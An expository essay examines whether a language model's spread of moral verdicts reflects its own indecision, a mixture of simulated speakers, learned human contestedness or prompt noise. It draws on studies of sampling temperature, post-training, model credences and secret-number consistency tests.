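# Whether a language model's spread of moral verdicts shows its own indecision or simulated human disagreement

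## What a verdict spread is and four ways to explain it

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People ask these models moral questions, sometimes for advice and sometimes for research, and the same model can give different answers to the same question in separate conversations. Researchers have measured this variation for several years but have not settled what explains it. It could come from the model's own uncertainty, from the many human writers whose text the model learned from, from an estimate of how people divide on the question, or from features of the prompt that have nothing to do with morality.

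A verdict is a model's answer to a moral question, reduced to one of a few options, such as "wrong" or "not wrong", or to a rating. Suppose a researcher asks a chat model "Is medical testing on animals morally wrong?" in 100 separate conversations and gets 60 answers of "wrong" and 40 of "not wrong". These sampled frequencies estimate the verdict spread, which is the probability distribution over verdicts that the model gives to one question under one prompt. The estimate is rough. If the true probability of "wrong" is 0.6, about 95 percent of such experiments will give between 50 and 70 answers of "wrong".

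Entropy puts the width of the spread into one number, in bits:

H = −0.6 × log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971

With two options, entropy is 0 when one is certain and 1 when both are equally likely. A 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.469, while a 60/40 split is close to the maximum. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (Pavlovic and Poesio, 2024) points out that entropy doesn't show which option is more likely. A model that answers "wrong" 60 percent of the time has the same entropy as a population in which 40 percent would say "wrong", even though their majorities are opposite.

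### Why a model has a distribution over answers

Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When the prompt asks for a very short answer, most of the verdict spread is visible in a single step. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) asked eight models to rate moral dilemmas from 1 to 7 and, for seven of the models, read the probabilities of the seven digits directly.

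The likelihood of a verdict is harder to measure in longer answers, because many different sentences can mean "wrong". In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) defined the likelihood of an action as the total probability of all token sequences that express a preference for it. There are too many of these sequences to list, so they estimated the likelihood by sampling answers, sorting them by meaning and counting how many preferred each action.

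The spread depends on a setting called temperature, so a reported spread means little unless the temperature is also given. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a single token decides the verdict, a 60/40 split in favor of "wrong" at temperature 1 becomes about 69/31 at temperature 0.5 and 55/45 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the answer is "wrong" every time. When Pavlovic and Poesio repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge whether messages were abusive or offensive, its answers were unanimous more often at lower temperatures.

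The probabilities come from training, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes in two phases. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of books, news articles, code and forum discussions. A model trained only this way is a base model. To predict how a forum argument continues, it has to model the people arguing, including their goals and ways of writing. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate personas. As the term is used here, a persona has stable traits and values.

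Training a model to predict text favors a spread of probabilities wherever the text varies. Suppose that 60 percent of the passages that raise the animal-testing question condemn the practice and 40 percent defend it, and that nothing earlier in the passage indicates which it will do. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.971 bits, when the model assigns 60 percent to condemnation and 40 percent to defense. If the model assigned 99 percent to condemnation, the average penalty would be 2.67 bits.

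In the second phase, post-training, developers take dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model until the Assistant's replies suit their preferences better. The outcome is a post-trained model, and the Assistant is the persona it presents by default. This phase can narrow the spread a great deal. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the formula for the best policy under a common form of post-training, which rewards preferred answers and penalises departures from the starting model:

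new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here a larger β means the penalty holds the model back less. If the old split is 60/40 for "wrong" and "wrong" earns slightly more reward, the odds of 1.5 to 1 grow by a factor of exp(β × reward gap). When β × reward gap is 3, the odds become about 30 to 1 and the split 97/3. A slight majority for "wrong" among the people who rated the training answers could produce such a gap.

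Dierking and colleagues also observed the narrowing during training. They fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions to favour one side of a cultural value, for example individualism over collectivism. With the simplest training method, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Commercial models may not narrow at the same speed, because their developers combine many aims, whereas this training was deliberately one-sided.

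### Four processes behind the same 60/40

On the **indecision reading**, the 100 answers come from one agent, the Assistant, who is undecided in the sense of having no settled view on the question. The Assistant sees reasons on both sides, with somewhat stronger ones for "wrong", and decides afresh in each conversation.

People's verdicts spread too. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Answers to one pair split 63 to 37, but the average participant gave their usual answer to that pair 86 percent of the time. If every participant had been undecided in the same 63/37 way, that figure would have been only a little above 63 percent. Most of the split was therefore disagreement between people, with a smaller amount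 of indecision within each of them. Boerstler and colleagues could work this out because they knew who gave each answer, but a list of 100 verdicts from a model doesn't include that information.

The **mixture reading** supposes that the labels are missing but the speakers are there. Disagreement is a difference between the views of several people or simulated speakers, each of whom may be certain. A mixture is a distribution that arises in two steps, first drawing a speaker and then drawing that speaker's verdict. If 60 percent of the speakers the model might simulate are sure that animal testing is wrong and 40 percent are sure that it is not, then

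P("wrong") = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

and nobody in the process is undecided.

Another possibility is that the model has learned roughly how people divide on a question and produces verdicts in that proportion, without simulating anyone in particular. This is the **contestedness reading**, where contestedness means how evenly a stated human population divides on a question. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports a May 2026 poll in which American adults divided almost evenly on medical testing on animals, while 83 percent found birth control morally acceptable. A model that tracked American opinion should therefore have a wide spread on animal testing and a much narrower one on birth control. The population has to be stated because groups differ in their views. Republicans, for example, were 23 percentage points more accepting of clothing made of animal fur than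 Democrats were.

On the **noise reading**, the split comes from things unrelated to the moral question. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million trials on ten recent models, which separately varied the answer word, the order of the options and the wording of the question ("approve" or "oppose"). Every configuration showed at least one bias of this kind. The largest overall bias was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off. Of this, −0.70 was a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the option printed last.

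Huang's model of a forced choice shows how such a pull can pass for a moral lean. Applied to the animal-testing question, it gives

P("wrong") = σ((θ + m) / s)

where σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's stance, m is the pull of the format and s sets how gradually the answer changes as the stance changes. With s = 0.49, a stance of 0.2 and no format pull give 60 percent. So do a stance of zero and a format pull of 0.2. Reversing the format changes the sign of m, which leaves the genuine lean at 60 percent and sends the spurious one to 40. As long as the researcher keeps one prompt, nothing distinguishes them.

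The system that runs the model can also add noise. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why answers can vary even at temperature 0. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. The differences are tiny, but they can change the answer when two tokens are almost tied.

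### What each reading predicts

Repeating the question in a new conversation does little to separate the four explanations. If the model and prompt are unchanged, all four predict roughly a 60/40 split again. Two conversations will then agree 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and three will all agree 28 percent of the time. Verdicts on most everyday dilemmas are much more stable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Over three identical runs at a temperature of 0.4, the models disagreed with themselves 4 to 13 percent of the time, depending on the model.

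The readings come apart more within a single conversation.

| Reading | The same question again | A related question, such as whether buying fur is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Indecision | The verdict may change, since nothing was settled | A similar lean where the same considerations apply, but the earlier verdict is a weak guide |
| Mixture | The same verdict, from the same speaker | A verdict that fits the speaker: someone who condemns animal testing will probably condemn fur |
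| Contestedness | A new draw at 60/40 | A draw at the share the model has learned for fur, whatever the earlier verdict was |
| Noise | The same pull, reversed if the options change places | The same pull towards a word or position, perhaps even on questions with no moral content |

These predictions assume that each process works alone, and all of them are complicated by the fact that a model's earlier answers are part of the text from which it predicts the next one. Wang and Koch made up answers and told models that they had given them earlier. The models were generally more influenced by these views than by the same views attributed to other sources. No speaker had actually given the invented answers, so a model that repeats its verdict may only be keeping the transcript consistent. An undecided agent who hates to contradict himself would also look much like a confident speaker, and in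 some set-ups we cannot tell the readings apart at all from verdicts alone.

### Combinations, base models and post-trained models

The processes can also operate together. A model might simulate several kinds of speaker, each a little undecided, under a prompt whose layout favours the answer "wrong". The kidney study found both disagreement and indecision in the same set of answers, and Huang's formula allows for both a stance and a format pull. It is therefore useful to ask how much each process contributes to a given spread, and the shares may differ between moral questions.

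The explanations may also differ between base and post-trained models. A prompt for a base model often leaves open who is speaking, so a mixture of speakers is the natural first guess. In a chat model, the dialogue format specifies the speaker, which makes it more plausible that the remaining spread is the Assistant's indecision. But the spread could equally be variety from the base model that post-training didn't remove.

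Post-trained models' verdicts are less spread out than they used to be. In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues found that most of their 28 models were uncertain in scenarios written to be ambiguous. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on 302 of those scenarios, with 60 answers per scenario, and found that newer releases from most developers sided much more firmly with the moral rule at stake. Models still differ widely. In Wang and Koch's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 put about 0.98 of its probability on its most common rating, and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 0.69. A narrow spread may reflect a settled view, or post-training may have turned a 60/40 split into a 97/3 split because the raters leaned slightly one way.

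### What depends on the answer

How the spread can be used depends on what it measures. A developer might want a model to abstain, or to pass the question to a person, whenever entropy is high. That is reasonable if 0.971 bits measures indecision, but if it measures contestedness, the model would abstain on every divisive question, including those on which the Assistant has a firm view. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, argue on similar grounds that one distribution should not be used both to flag likely errors and to represent a population (in statistical terms, to express both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty). A user seeking moral advice usually asks once and sees one draw, with no sign of the other 40 percent. If the model is undecided, it ought to say so, but if it has a firm view on a contested question, it might mention that many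 people disagree. Survey research depends most on the spread. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) puts each dilemma to a model as many times as there are human judgments of it and compares the shares. This procedure can replace a poll only if the spread tracks a population. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, made a similar comparison on kidney allocation. People chose the less popular patient 17 percent of the time, while the tabulated models did so between 0.2 and 6 percent of the time, so a poll of those models would have missed most of the human minority.

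## The view that the spread is the model's own uncertainty

In philosophy, a credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition. Someone who is 60 percent confident that animal testing is wrong has a credence of 0.6 in that proposition. On the indecision reading, a model has something like a credence in each moral verdict, and the spread of its sampled answers measures those credences. The first claim is easier to defend than the second.

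### Credence without feeling

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, work out what it would take for a model to have credences. They rely on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role, regardless of what it is made of. A credence is then an internal state that carries a degree of confidence and helps explain what the system does. This account doesn't require the model to feel hesitant, and Keeling and Street point out that one can accept it and still deny that models have conscious experience. They found it plausible that models have such credences but thought the evidence available in 2024 was inconclusive.

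*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) has since added strong behavioural evidence. It tests whether one hidden number between 0 and 1 could explain many different answers about the same case. Nine models each received 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case had 16 prompts, some for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder inferred the hidden number from a model's answers to some prompts and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the actual answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons, while weaker models were much less predictable.

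None of these domains was moral, and accuracy, a common test of belief, is hard to apply to moral questions. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a proposal by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein that an internal state should count as a belief only if it meets conditions such as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. We can't score accuracy on a contested moral question because there is no agreed answer, but we can look for other signs of indecision. If a model is undecided about animal testing, its probabilities should stay much the same when the question is reworded and change when someone adds a morally relevant fact. They should also be more evenly divided on harder questions.

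### The MoralChoice survey

The link with difficulty was the main subject of MoralChoice, a survey that Scherrer and colleagues gave to 28 models in 2023. They built it on ten rules of common morality, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". For the low-ambiguity set, GPT-4 drafted 1,142 scenarios, each with one favourable action and one that broke a rule. The researchers removed duplicates, and three annotators judged whether one action in each scenario was clearly better, which left 687 scenarios. In one, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them.

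For the high-ambiguity set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand, ten for each rule. They used an older OpenAI model to generate more in the same style, reviewed 2,000 drafts and kept 680. In one of these, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

The models came from seven companies and ranged from one with 80 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to GPT-4. All had received some form of post-training. Scherrer and colleagues put each scenario in six forms, combining three wordings with two orders of the actions. At temperature 1, they sampled ten answers per form for ambiguous scenarios and five for clear ones. For a scenario x, an action a and possible answers s, the action likelihood described earlier is

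p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers s that favour a

Averaging this over the six question forms z gives the marginal action likelihood:

p̄(a | x) = (1/6) × Σ p(a | z(x))

The marginal action entropy is the entropy of that average:

H = −Σ p̄(a | x) × log₂ p̄(a | x), summed over the two actions

A high value can come from hesitation under each wording or from switching sides between wordings, so Scherrer and colleagues also measured these separately. With equal weights on the forms, the two parts add up exactly:

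marginal action entropy = average entropy within a form + inconsistency between forms

Suppose one model is split 50/50 on the mother's request under each of the six forms, while another always refuses under three forms and always assists under the other three. Both have a marginal action entropy of 1 bit, but only the first looks undecided, because its entropy comes entirely from hesitation (1 + 0) and the second's comes entirely from sensitivity to wording (0 + 1).

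In clear scenarios, most models put a high probability on the commonsense action. The main exceptions were six of the smallest models. Three small OpenAI models were certain under each wording but inconsistent between wordings, while small models from Google and BigScience were uncertain whatever the wording. Most of the 28 models were uncertain in ambiguous scenarios, so for that generation of models, the spread was wider when the scenario was harder.

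Seven models, most of them large, leaned clearly one way even in ambiguous scenarios. Their average entropy was 0.7, which corresponds to a split of about 80/20. Four of them (GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2) also agreed closely with each other. Their action likelihoods correlated at 0.75 or higher for every pair, but never above 0.28 with any model in a group that included the open models. For example, all four strongly preferred refusing to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had produced these leanings.

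Two features of the survey weaken it as evidence of indecision. When a model gave no valid answer to one form of a scenario, the researchers recorded a likelihood of 50 percent for that form, so a refusal to choose looked like complete indecision. People also often disagree about scenarios that are hard to decide, so a spread that tracked human opinion could have widened on them too.

### What later models do

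Sauter and Schirmer found firmer verdicts in newer models. The median probability of breaking the moral rule was below one half in 19 of their 22 models and tended to be below a quarter in newer releases. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, but a check with it switched on showed only marginal differences.

Other work on recent models also finds narrow spreads. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) applied marginal action entropy to Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3. All four were generally consistent, although o3 varied more and produced the highest-entropy cases. The prompts told the models to take a clear stance, which may have discouraged hedging but doesn't explain why they took the same stance each time.

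*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports 100 runs for each of 576 combinations of model and dilemma, at a temperature of 0.7. In 52 percent of the combinations, the model made the same choice all 100 times. The rate was 70 percent for dilemmas about saving many people or few, and 40 percent for those about saving the young or the old. GPT-4o gave 100 identical answers about twice as often as Mistral Large. The low temperature narrows the spread, but not enough to explain so many identical answers. If a single token decides the answer, a model that picks the minority option 10 percent of the time at temperature 1 would still pick it about 4 percent of the time at 0.7. All 100 answers would then be identical in only about one in 70 sets of runs.

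### Whether the spread responds to reasons

Sauter and Schirmer also tested what happens when the moral facts change. They rewrote the scenarios to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the suffering more vividly or replace a stranger with a family member. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Firmly rule-abiding models moved about as much as hesitant ones. The same kinds of change moved the answers of 132 surveyed people in the same direction by 8 to 12 points, though people responded most to family ties and the models mostly to consequences. We would expect such shifts if the probabilities reflected a balance of reasons.

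The probabilities also change in response to morally irrelevant text. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short stories before the MoralChoice scenarios, about things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. In ambiguous scenarios, the probability of an action changed by 10 to 21 points on average, depending on the model. These averages ignore the direction of each change, whereas Sauter and Schirmer let opposite changes cancel out, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Three of the four models were also small. Still, a credence about assisted suicide shouldn't depend on a story about a picnic. A defender can reply that people's moral judgments may be sensitive to smells and noise too, and we don't conclude that people are never uncertain. The models could therefore still be undecided, but a credence that changes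 this easily is hard to measure with one prompt.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found further evidence that the spread picks out hard cases. They sampled 15 answers to each of 200 Reddit posts, and entropy helped to predict which verdicts would change when they edited the posts. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. They also examined the written reasoning of three models trained to reason at length. When one model rechecked its conclusion about a post, the others rechecked theirs 85 percent of the time. Posts that led to rechecking under all three prompt formats got the same verdict across formats 38 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for posts that led to none. This resembles deliberation over difficult cases. However, edits can easily tip a nearly even split whatever produced it, so entropy would also help to predict changed verdicts if one of the other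 readings were correct.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from a network's internal activity. The probes covered six moral themes, such as care and loyalty. The internal pattern for a dilemma partly combined the patterns for the conflicting values, but most of it was specific to the conflict. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model represents the moral tension itself, without having resolved it beforehand. That fits indecision, but a model would also need to represent the tension to write convincingly about other people's arguments.

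### What developers ask for

Developers' published aims help show whether they are trying to train moral uncertainty into their models. The AI company Anthropic trains its model Claude using a document called a constitution. Fortune (2026) describes the 2023 version as a list of principles drawn from sources such as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When Anthropic announced a new version in January 2026, it said it wanted Claude to show good judgment in real decisions, "including in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement". It also warned that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution.

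OpenAI's first Model Spec, a 2024 document on how its models should behave, included "Express uncertainty" and "Assume an objective point of view" among its defaults. In the 2025 version, an objective point of view meant presenting significant viewpoints fairly without taking an editorial stance, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. OpenAI later said that it did not want models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would leave OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

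Anthropic's aim assumes an agent that can be unsure about ethics, so it is natural to read Claude's spread of verdicts as indecision. Under OpenAI's aims, a balanced answer may just reflect a policy of neutrality. But a wise adviser who was 60 percent sure of a verdict would say so in every conversation, and neither company's stated aim calls for verdicts that change from one conversation to the next.

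### Uncertainty without a spread

This leads to the main objection. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that animal testing is wrong, has to answer in one word and cares only about being right. If it says "wrong" with probability q, its chance of being right is

0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The chance of being right rises with q, so the agent should say "wrong" every time. It will then be right with probability 0.6, compared with 0.52 if it split its answers 60/40. Its verdicts will have zero entropy even though its uncertainty is 0.971 bits.

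Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, make the same point about factual questions. A rational agent scored only on correctness gives the answer it considers most probable. Sampled frequencies equal a model's credences only if the model gives each answer in proportion to its credence in it, an assumption they call sampling faithfulness. Much research on model confidence relies on this assumption without stating it.

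We can use Smolin and Wilder's equation for yes-or-no decisions to see how much depends on it:

log-odds of answering "yes" = α + β × log-odds of the belief

When α is 0, the odds of the answer are the odds of the belief raised to the power β. If β is 1, a credence of 0.6 gives a 60/40 spread, as sampling faithfulness requires. If β is 5, the same credence gives 88/12, and if β is 10, it gives 98/2. Conversely, a 60/40 spread from a model with a β of 5 would mean a credence of only 0.52.

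Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models came closer to a threshold rule, answering one way whenever the belief was above some level and the other way whenever it was below. That corresponds to a large β. If the same is true of moral questions, the narrowing since 2023 may mean that models have become more consistent in giving their best answer, rather than surer about assisted suicide.

Keeling and Street also object that a credence should belong to the model, whereas the spread changes with the temperature, which the user chooses. They suggest that a temperature of 1, with no unlikely tokens cut off, is the least arbitrary choice because it reproduces the distribution the model learned. Even then, they know of no mechanism that would make the frequencies track credences. Nor is there an obvious way to turn 70 percent on "yes" and 12 percent on "probably" into a single credence. Forced-choice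 surveys avoid this problem by ruling out words like "probably", which an undecided agent would most naturally use.

### How often people write something

Training on text rewards a model for giving verdicts in proportion to how often they appear in the text. How often a verdict appears is different from how well supported it is, so this training does not supply the missing assumption.

Suppose 60 percent of the passages that mention a folk remedy claim that it works, while medical literature elsewhere in the training data shows that it doesn't. To predict those passages well, the model should give 60 percent to the false claim, even if it has enough information to work out the truth. Similarly, 60 percent for "wrong" could be the best prediction for text about animal testing whether the model is undecided, convinced or has no view. The figure also depends on how much each side writes. If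 people who condemn animal testing post more often than people who accept it, their share of the text will exceed their share of the population.

After post-training, the spread combines how often people wrote each verdict with how much the raters liked it. Neither is a degree of confidence, although either could correlate with one.

### Replies to the objection

A defender can reply that sampled frequencies do carry information about uncertainty on questions whose answers we can check. Matta and colleagues compared three measures of confidence on 1,500 factual questions, using a Qwen reasoning model. The share of 16 sampled answers that agreed scored 0.825 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's stated confidence scored 0.559, and the probability it gave to its answer being true scored 0.596.

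The same experiments also counted against reading the shares as credences. On 31 percent of a separate set of two-step questions, the sampled answers agreed more on the full question than on its last step, even when the researchers had supplied the answer to the first step. The last step alone can't be harder than the whole question, so either the model's credences were incoherent or sampling didn't reveal them. A similar test would work for moral questions, where there is no answer key. For instance, a model shouldn't be more confident that all animal testing is wrong than that testing cosmetics on animals is wrong.

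Another reply is that an agent can vary its verdicts without choosing at random, because it may reason differently each time. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, and then sampled several probability estimates after each. Differences in reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the estimates. So a model might always give the answer it thinks best and still produce a spread, because its credence that an act is wrong differs from one conversation to the next. If these credences follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.08, about 60 percent of them will be above one half, which gives a 60/40 spread. The spread then does come from the model's indecision, but the 60 percent is how often its reasoning favours "wrong", which is higher than its average credence of 0.52. This explanation also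 requires the model to reason before it answers, so it does little to explain the spread in surveys that read the verdict from a single token.

A more radical reply is that the model has no credence beyond its disposition to give certain answers. On this view, being undecided about animal testing means being disposed to answer either way, so the spread measures indecision by definition. But a mixture of confident speakers would have the same disposition. To distinguish the two, the defender has to link the spread to something else that undecided agents do, such as hedging or declining to answer.

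The defender could also maintain that the model has a credence but measure it differently. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, asking the best models for a single probability recovered over 90 percent of the predictive power of all their other answers combined. Matta and colleagues got much worse results from stated confidence, but they asked a different model how sure it was of an answer it had just given, and it usually said it was nearly certain. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers probabilities read from a model's internal activity, but treats them as estimates of how strongly the model's representations support a claim, since there may be no single credence.

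Comparing a model's stated probability on a moral question with its spread of verdicts would help test this view. If a model puts the probability that animal testing is wrong at 60 percent but answers "wrong" 100 times out of 100, it is plausibly uncertain even though its verdicts show no spread. If its stated probability is 95 percent but its verdicts split 60/40, its own uncertainty is a poor explanation of the split.

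## The view that the spread is a mixture of simulated speakers

The mixture reading attributes a split in a model's verdicts to different simulated speakers, each of whom may be quite sure. It was first applied to base models, which learn to predict the writing of millions of people who disagree with one another.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors are A-type and believe one set of propositions, a third are B-type and believe a different set, and the rest are O-type and believe everything in both sets, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article has a single author, who writes only what they believe. Separate articles therefore contradict each other, but any one article by an A-type or B-type author is coherent.

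Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them without author labels. Of the network's new articles, 31 percent fitted an A-type author, 33 percent fitted a B-type author and 36 percent could only have come from an O-type author. A simple classifier identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. If each token is one proposition and the two sets of beliefs don't overlap, no classifier could do much better, because an O-type author's first five propositions will all come from the same set in about one article in 16. Even a perfect classifier would therefore misjudge about 2 percent of all articles at that point.

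The internal state also controlled what the network wrote. When Andreas initialized it to the average state for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89 percent of the time. The network as a whole believed neither set of propositions. Andreas argues that in a model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs, beliefs "exist only for individual agents being modeled in context".

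Real text is messier, but product reviews come close to the encyclopedia, since reviewers contradict each other while most reviews are consistent within themselves. Andreas describes an experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit in the network tracked whether a reviewer was pleased, with 92 percent accuracy on film reviews, and forcing its value up or down changed the tone of the network's writing. Larger models of the time still contradicted themselves. One wrote about a narrator who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, but whose mother had always made it for them.

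### Speakers and their weights

For a moral question, the mixture reading gives this formula:

p(verdict | question) = Σ p(speaker | prompt) × p(verdict | speaker, question), summed over the speakers

The first factor is a speaker's weight, which is the probability that this speaker is the one talking, given everything in the prompt. The second is the spread of that speaker's own verdicts. The speakers don't have to be certain. If half the weight is on people who would call animal testing wrong 90 percent of the time, and half is on people who would do so 30 percent of the time, the total is again 60 percent.

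A single 60/40 split combines two kinds of uncertainty that the formula separates. The second factor describes the speaker's indecision, in the ordinary sense. The first describes uncertainty about who is speaking, not about animal testing, and it belongs to the model as a predictor, if it belongs to anyone. Similarly, someone who finds an unsigned letter may be unsure whether a vegan or a butcher wrote it, even though neither has doubts about eating meat.

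A prompt can therefore change the verdict without supplying a reason. Suppose that 60 percent of the weight is on confident critics of animal testing and 40 percent on confident defenders, and that critics are ten times as likely to write "I've been vegan for years". Adding that sentence raises the odds of "wrong" from 1.5 to 15, a probability of about 94 percent, without changing any simulated speaker's view. Text with no moral content might work the same way. The stories about picnics and smells in Shaw and colleagues' experiment may have shifted models' answers because they were evidence about what kind of person was writing, though noise could explain the shifts equally well.

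### Characters held open

Andreas points out that a model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and that each sampled token adds information about the speaker. Nothing in the software picks a speaker before generating the text, though the formula suggests such a step.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model behind a dialogue system as a simulator and the characters it plays as simulacra, terms that had circulated online since 2022. At any moment, many characters fit the conversation so far. Shanahan and colleagues call this distribution of characters a superposition, and each new token narrows it. They compare the system to an improvising actor who discovers the role while playing it.

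Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A person who plays honestly picks an object and sticks to it, but a dialogue system produces answers that fit its earlier ones without ever picking an object. If the guesser gives up, the system names an object, but when the guesser regenerates that reply, the system sometimes names a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. The object couldn't change this way if the system had chosen one at the start.

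Shanahan and colleagues think that characters work like the secret object. A conversation about animal testing might be compatible with both a critic and a defender until the user asks for a verdict, and regenerating the reply might produce the other character. In their view, there is no authentic voice behind the characters whose opinion we could ask for instead: "it is role-play all the way down". However, they were writing about base models and took no position on whether a model explicitly represents the characters internally.

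### Tests with secret numbers and words

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) later tested the claim about commitment by showing two recent open models ten numbered options and telling them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run. Since a model's internal state depends only on the text it has processed, no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When Shkolnikov then asked which option they had chosen, the answers spread across all ten. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models assigned it about 99.9 percent probability. In another version, Shkolnikov let the model sample a choice and added it to the conversation, and later answers agreed with it in about 99 percent of cases. The models' explanations for their choice also matched whichever option had been sampled.

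Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove more generally that a model that sees only the public conversation can't be faithful to two different secrets that both fit it. Suppose the guesser in Hangman has uncovered "_able", so the word could still be "table" or "cable", and next guesses T. The host must accept the guess if the secret is "table" and reject it if the secret is "cable", but the model has the same probabilities of accepting and rejecting in either case. Baldelli and colleagues also stopped games midway and continued them in several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked whether it was some other word that still fitted. Standard chat models failed this test at every size, but giving a model private notes that lasted from one turn to the next restored consistency.

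These results depend on where a system can store information. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) note in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that some newer systems keep the model's hidden reasoning between turns, and that a model could write its secret there. In November 2026, they played five games of Bulls-and-Cows with ChatGPT Voice as the host, who picks a five-digit number and scores each guess. In every game, ChatGPT claimed to have a number but contradicted its own scores, starting between the fourth and seventh turns. So current systems don't always show even the consistency that Shanahan and colleagues described.

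An older experiment points to a similar weakness. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, and then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. For an agent with a number in mind, the ten probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't chosen a number. That is right, but these models weren't behaving as faithful mixtures either, because a model that said "yes" to each number in proportion to its probability would also have reached a total of 1. For any single number, "no" is the safer answer, and they nearly always gave it. A "no" to a moral question could come from the same habit, whichever speakers the model might otherwise simulate.

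A perfect mixture would be very hard to detect. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that never chooses a number and answers each guess as if it had just picked a number at random from those still possible. Its games lasted 5.92 guesses on average, the same as games with a host that had a fixed number. The outcomes are therefore the same whether the speaker is drawn first or emerges along the way, and the mixture formula is correct for both.

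### From secret numbers to moral views

For moral verdicts, the tests rule out the version of the mixture reading in which one speaker is already in place before the model answers. Suppose a researcher asks about animal testing in 100 conversations with the same prompt, and the verdict is the first token of the reply. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the model is in the same state each time just before it answers, so a confident critic can't already be in place in 60 of the conversations and a defender in the other 40. If there are two speakers, both are still possible until the model samples the verdict.

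*Hidden Commitment* (2026) describes a Qwen model answering questions from prompts that contained two documents with conflicting answers. A probe of the model's internal activity predicted almost perfectly which document the model would follow (0.994, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but only while the model was forming its answer. A probe at the end of the prompt did much worse. Because the conflict was between documents rather than characters, this supports the account of Shanahan and colleagues only by analogy.

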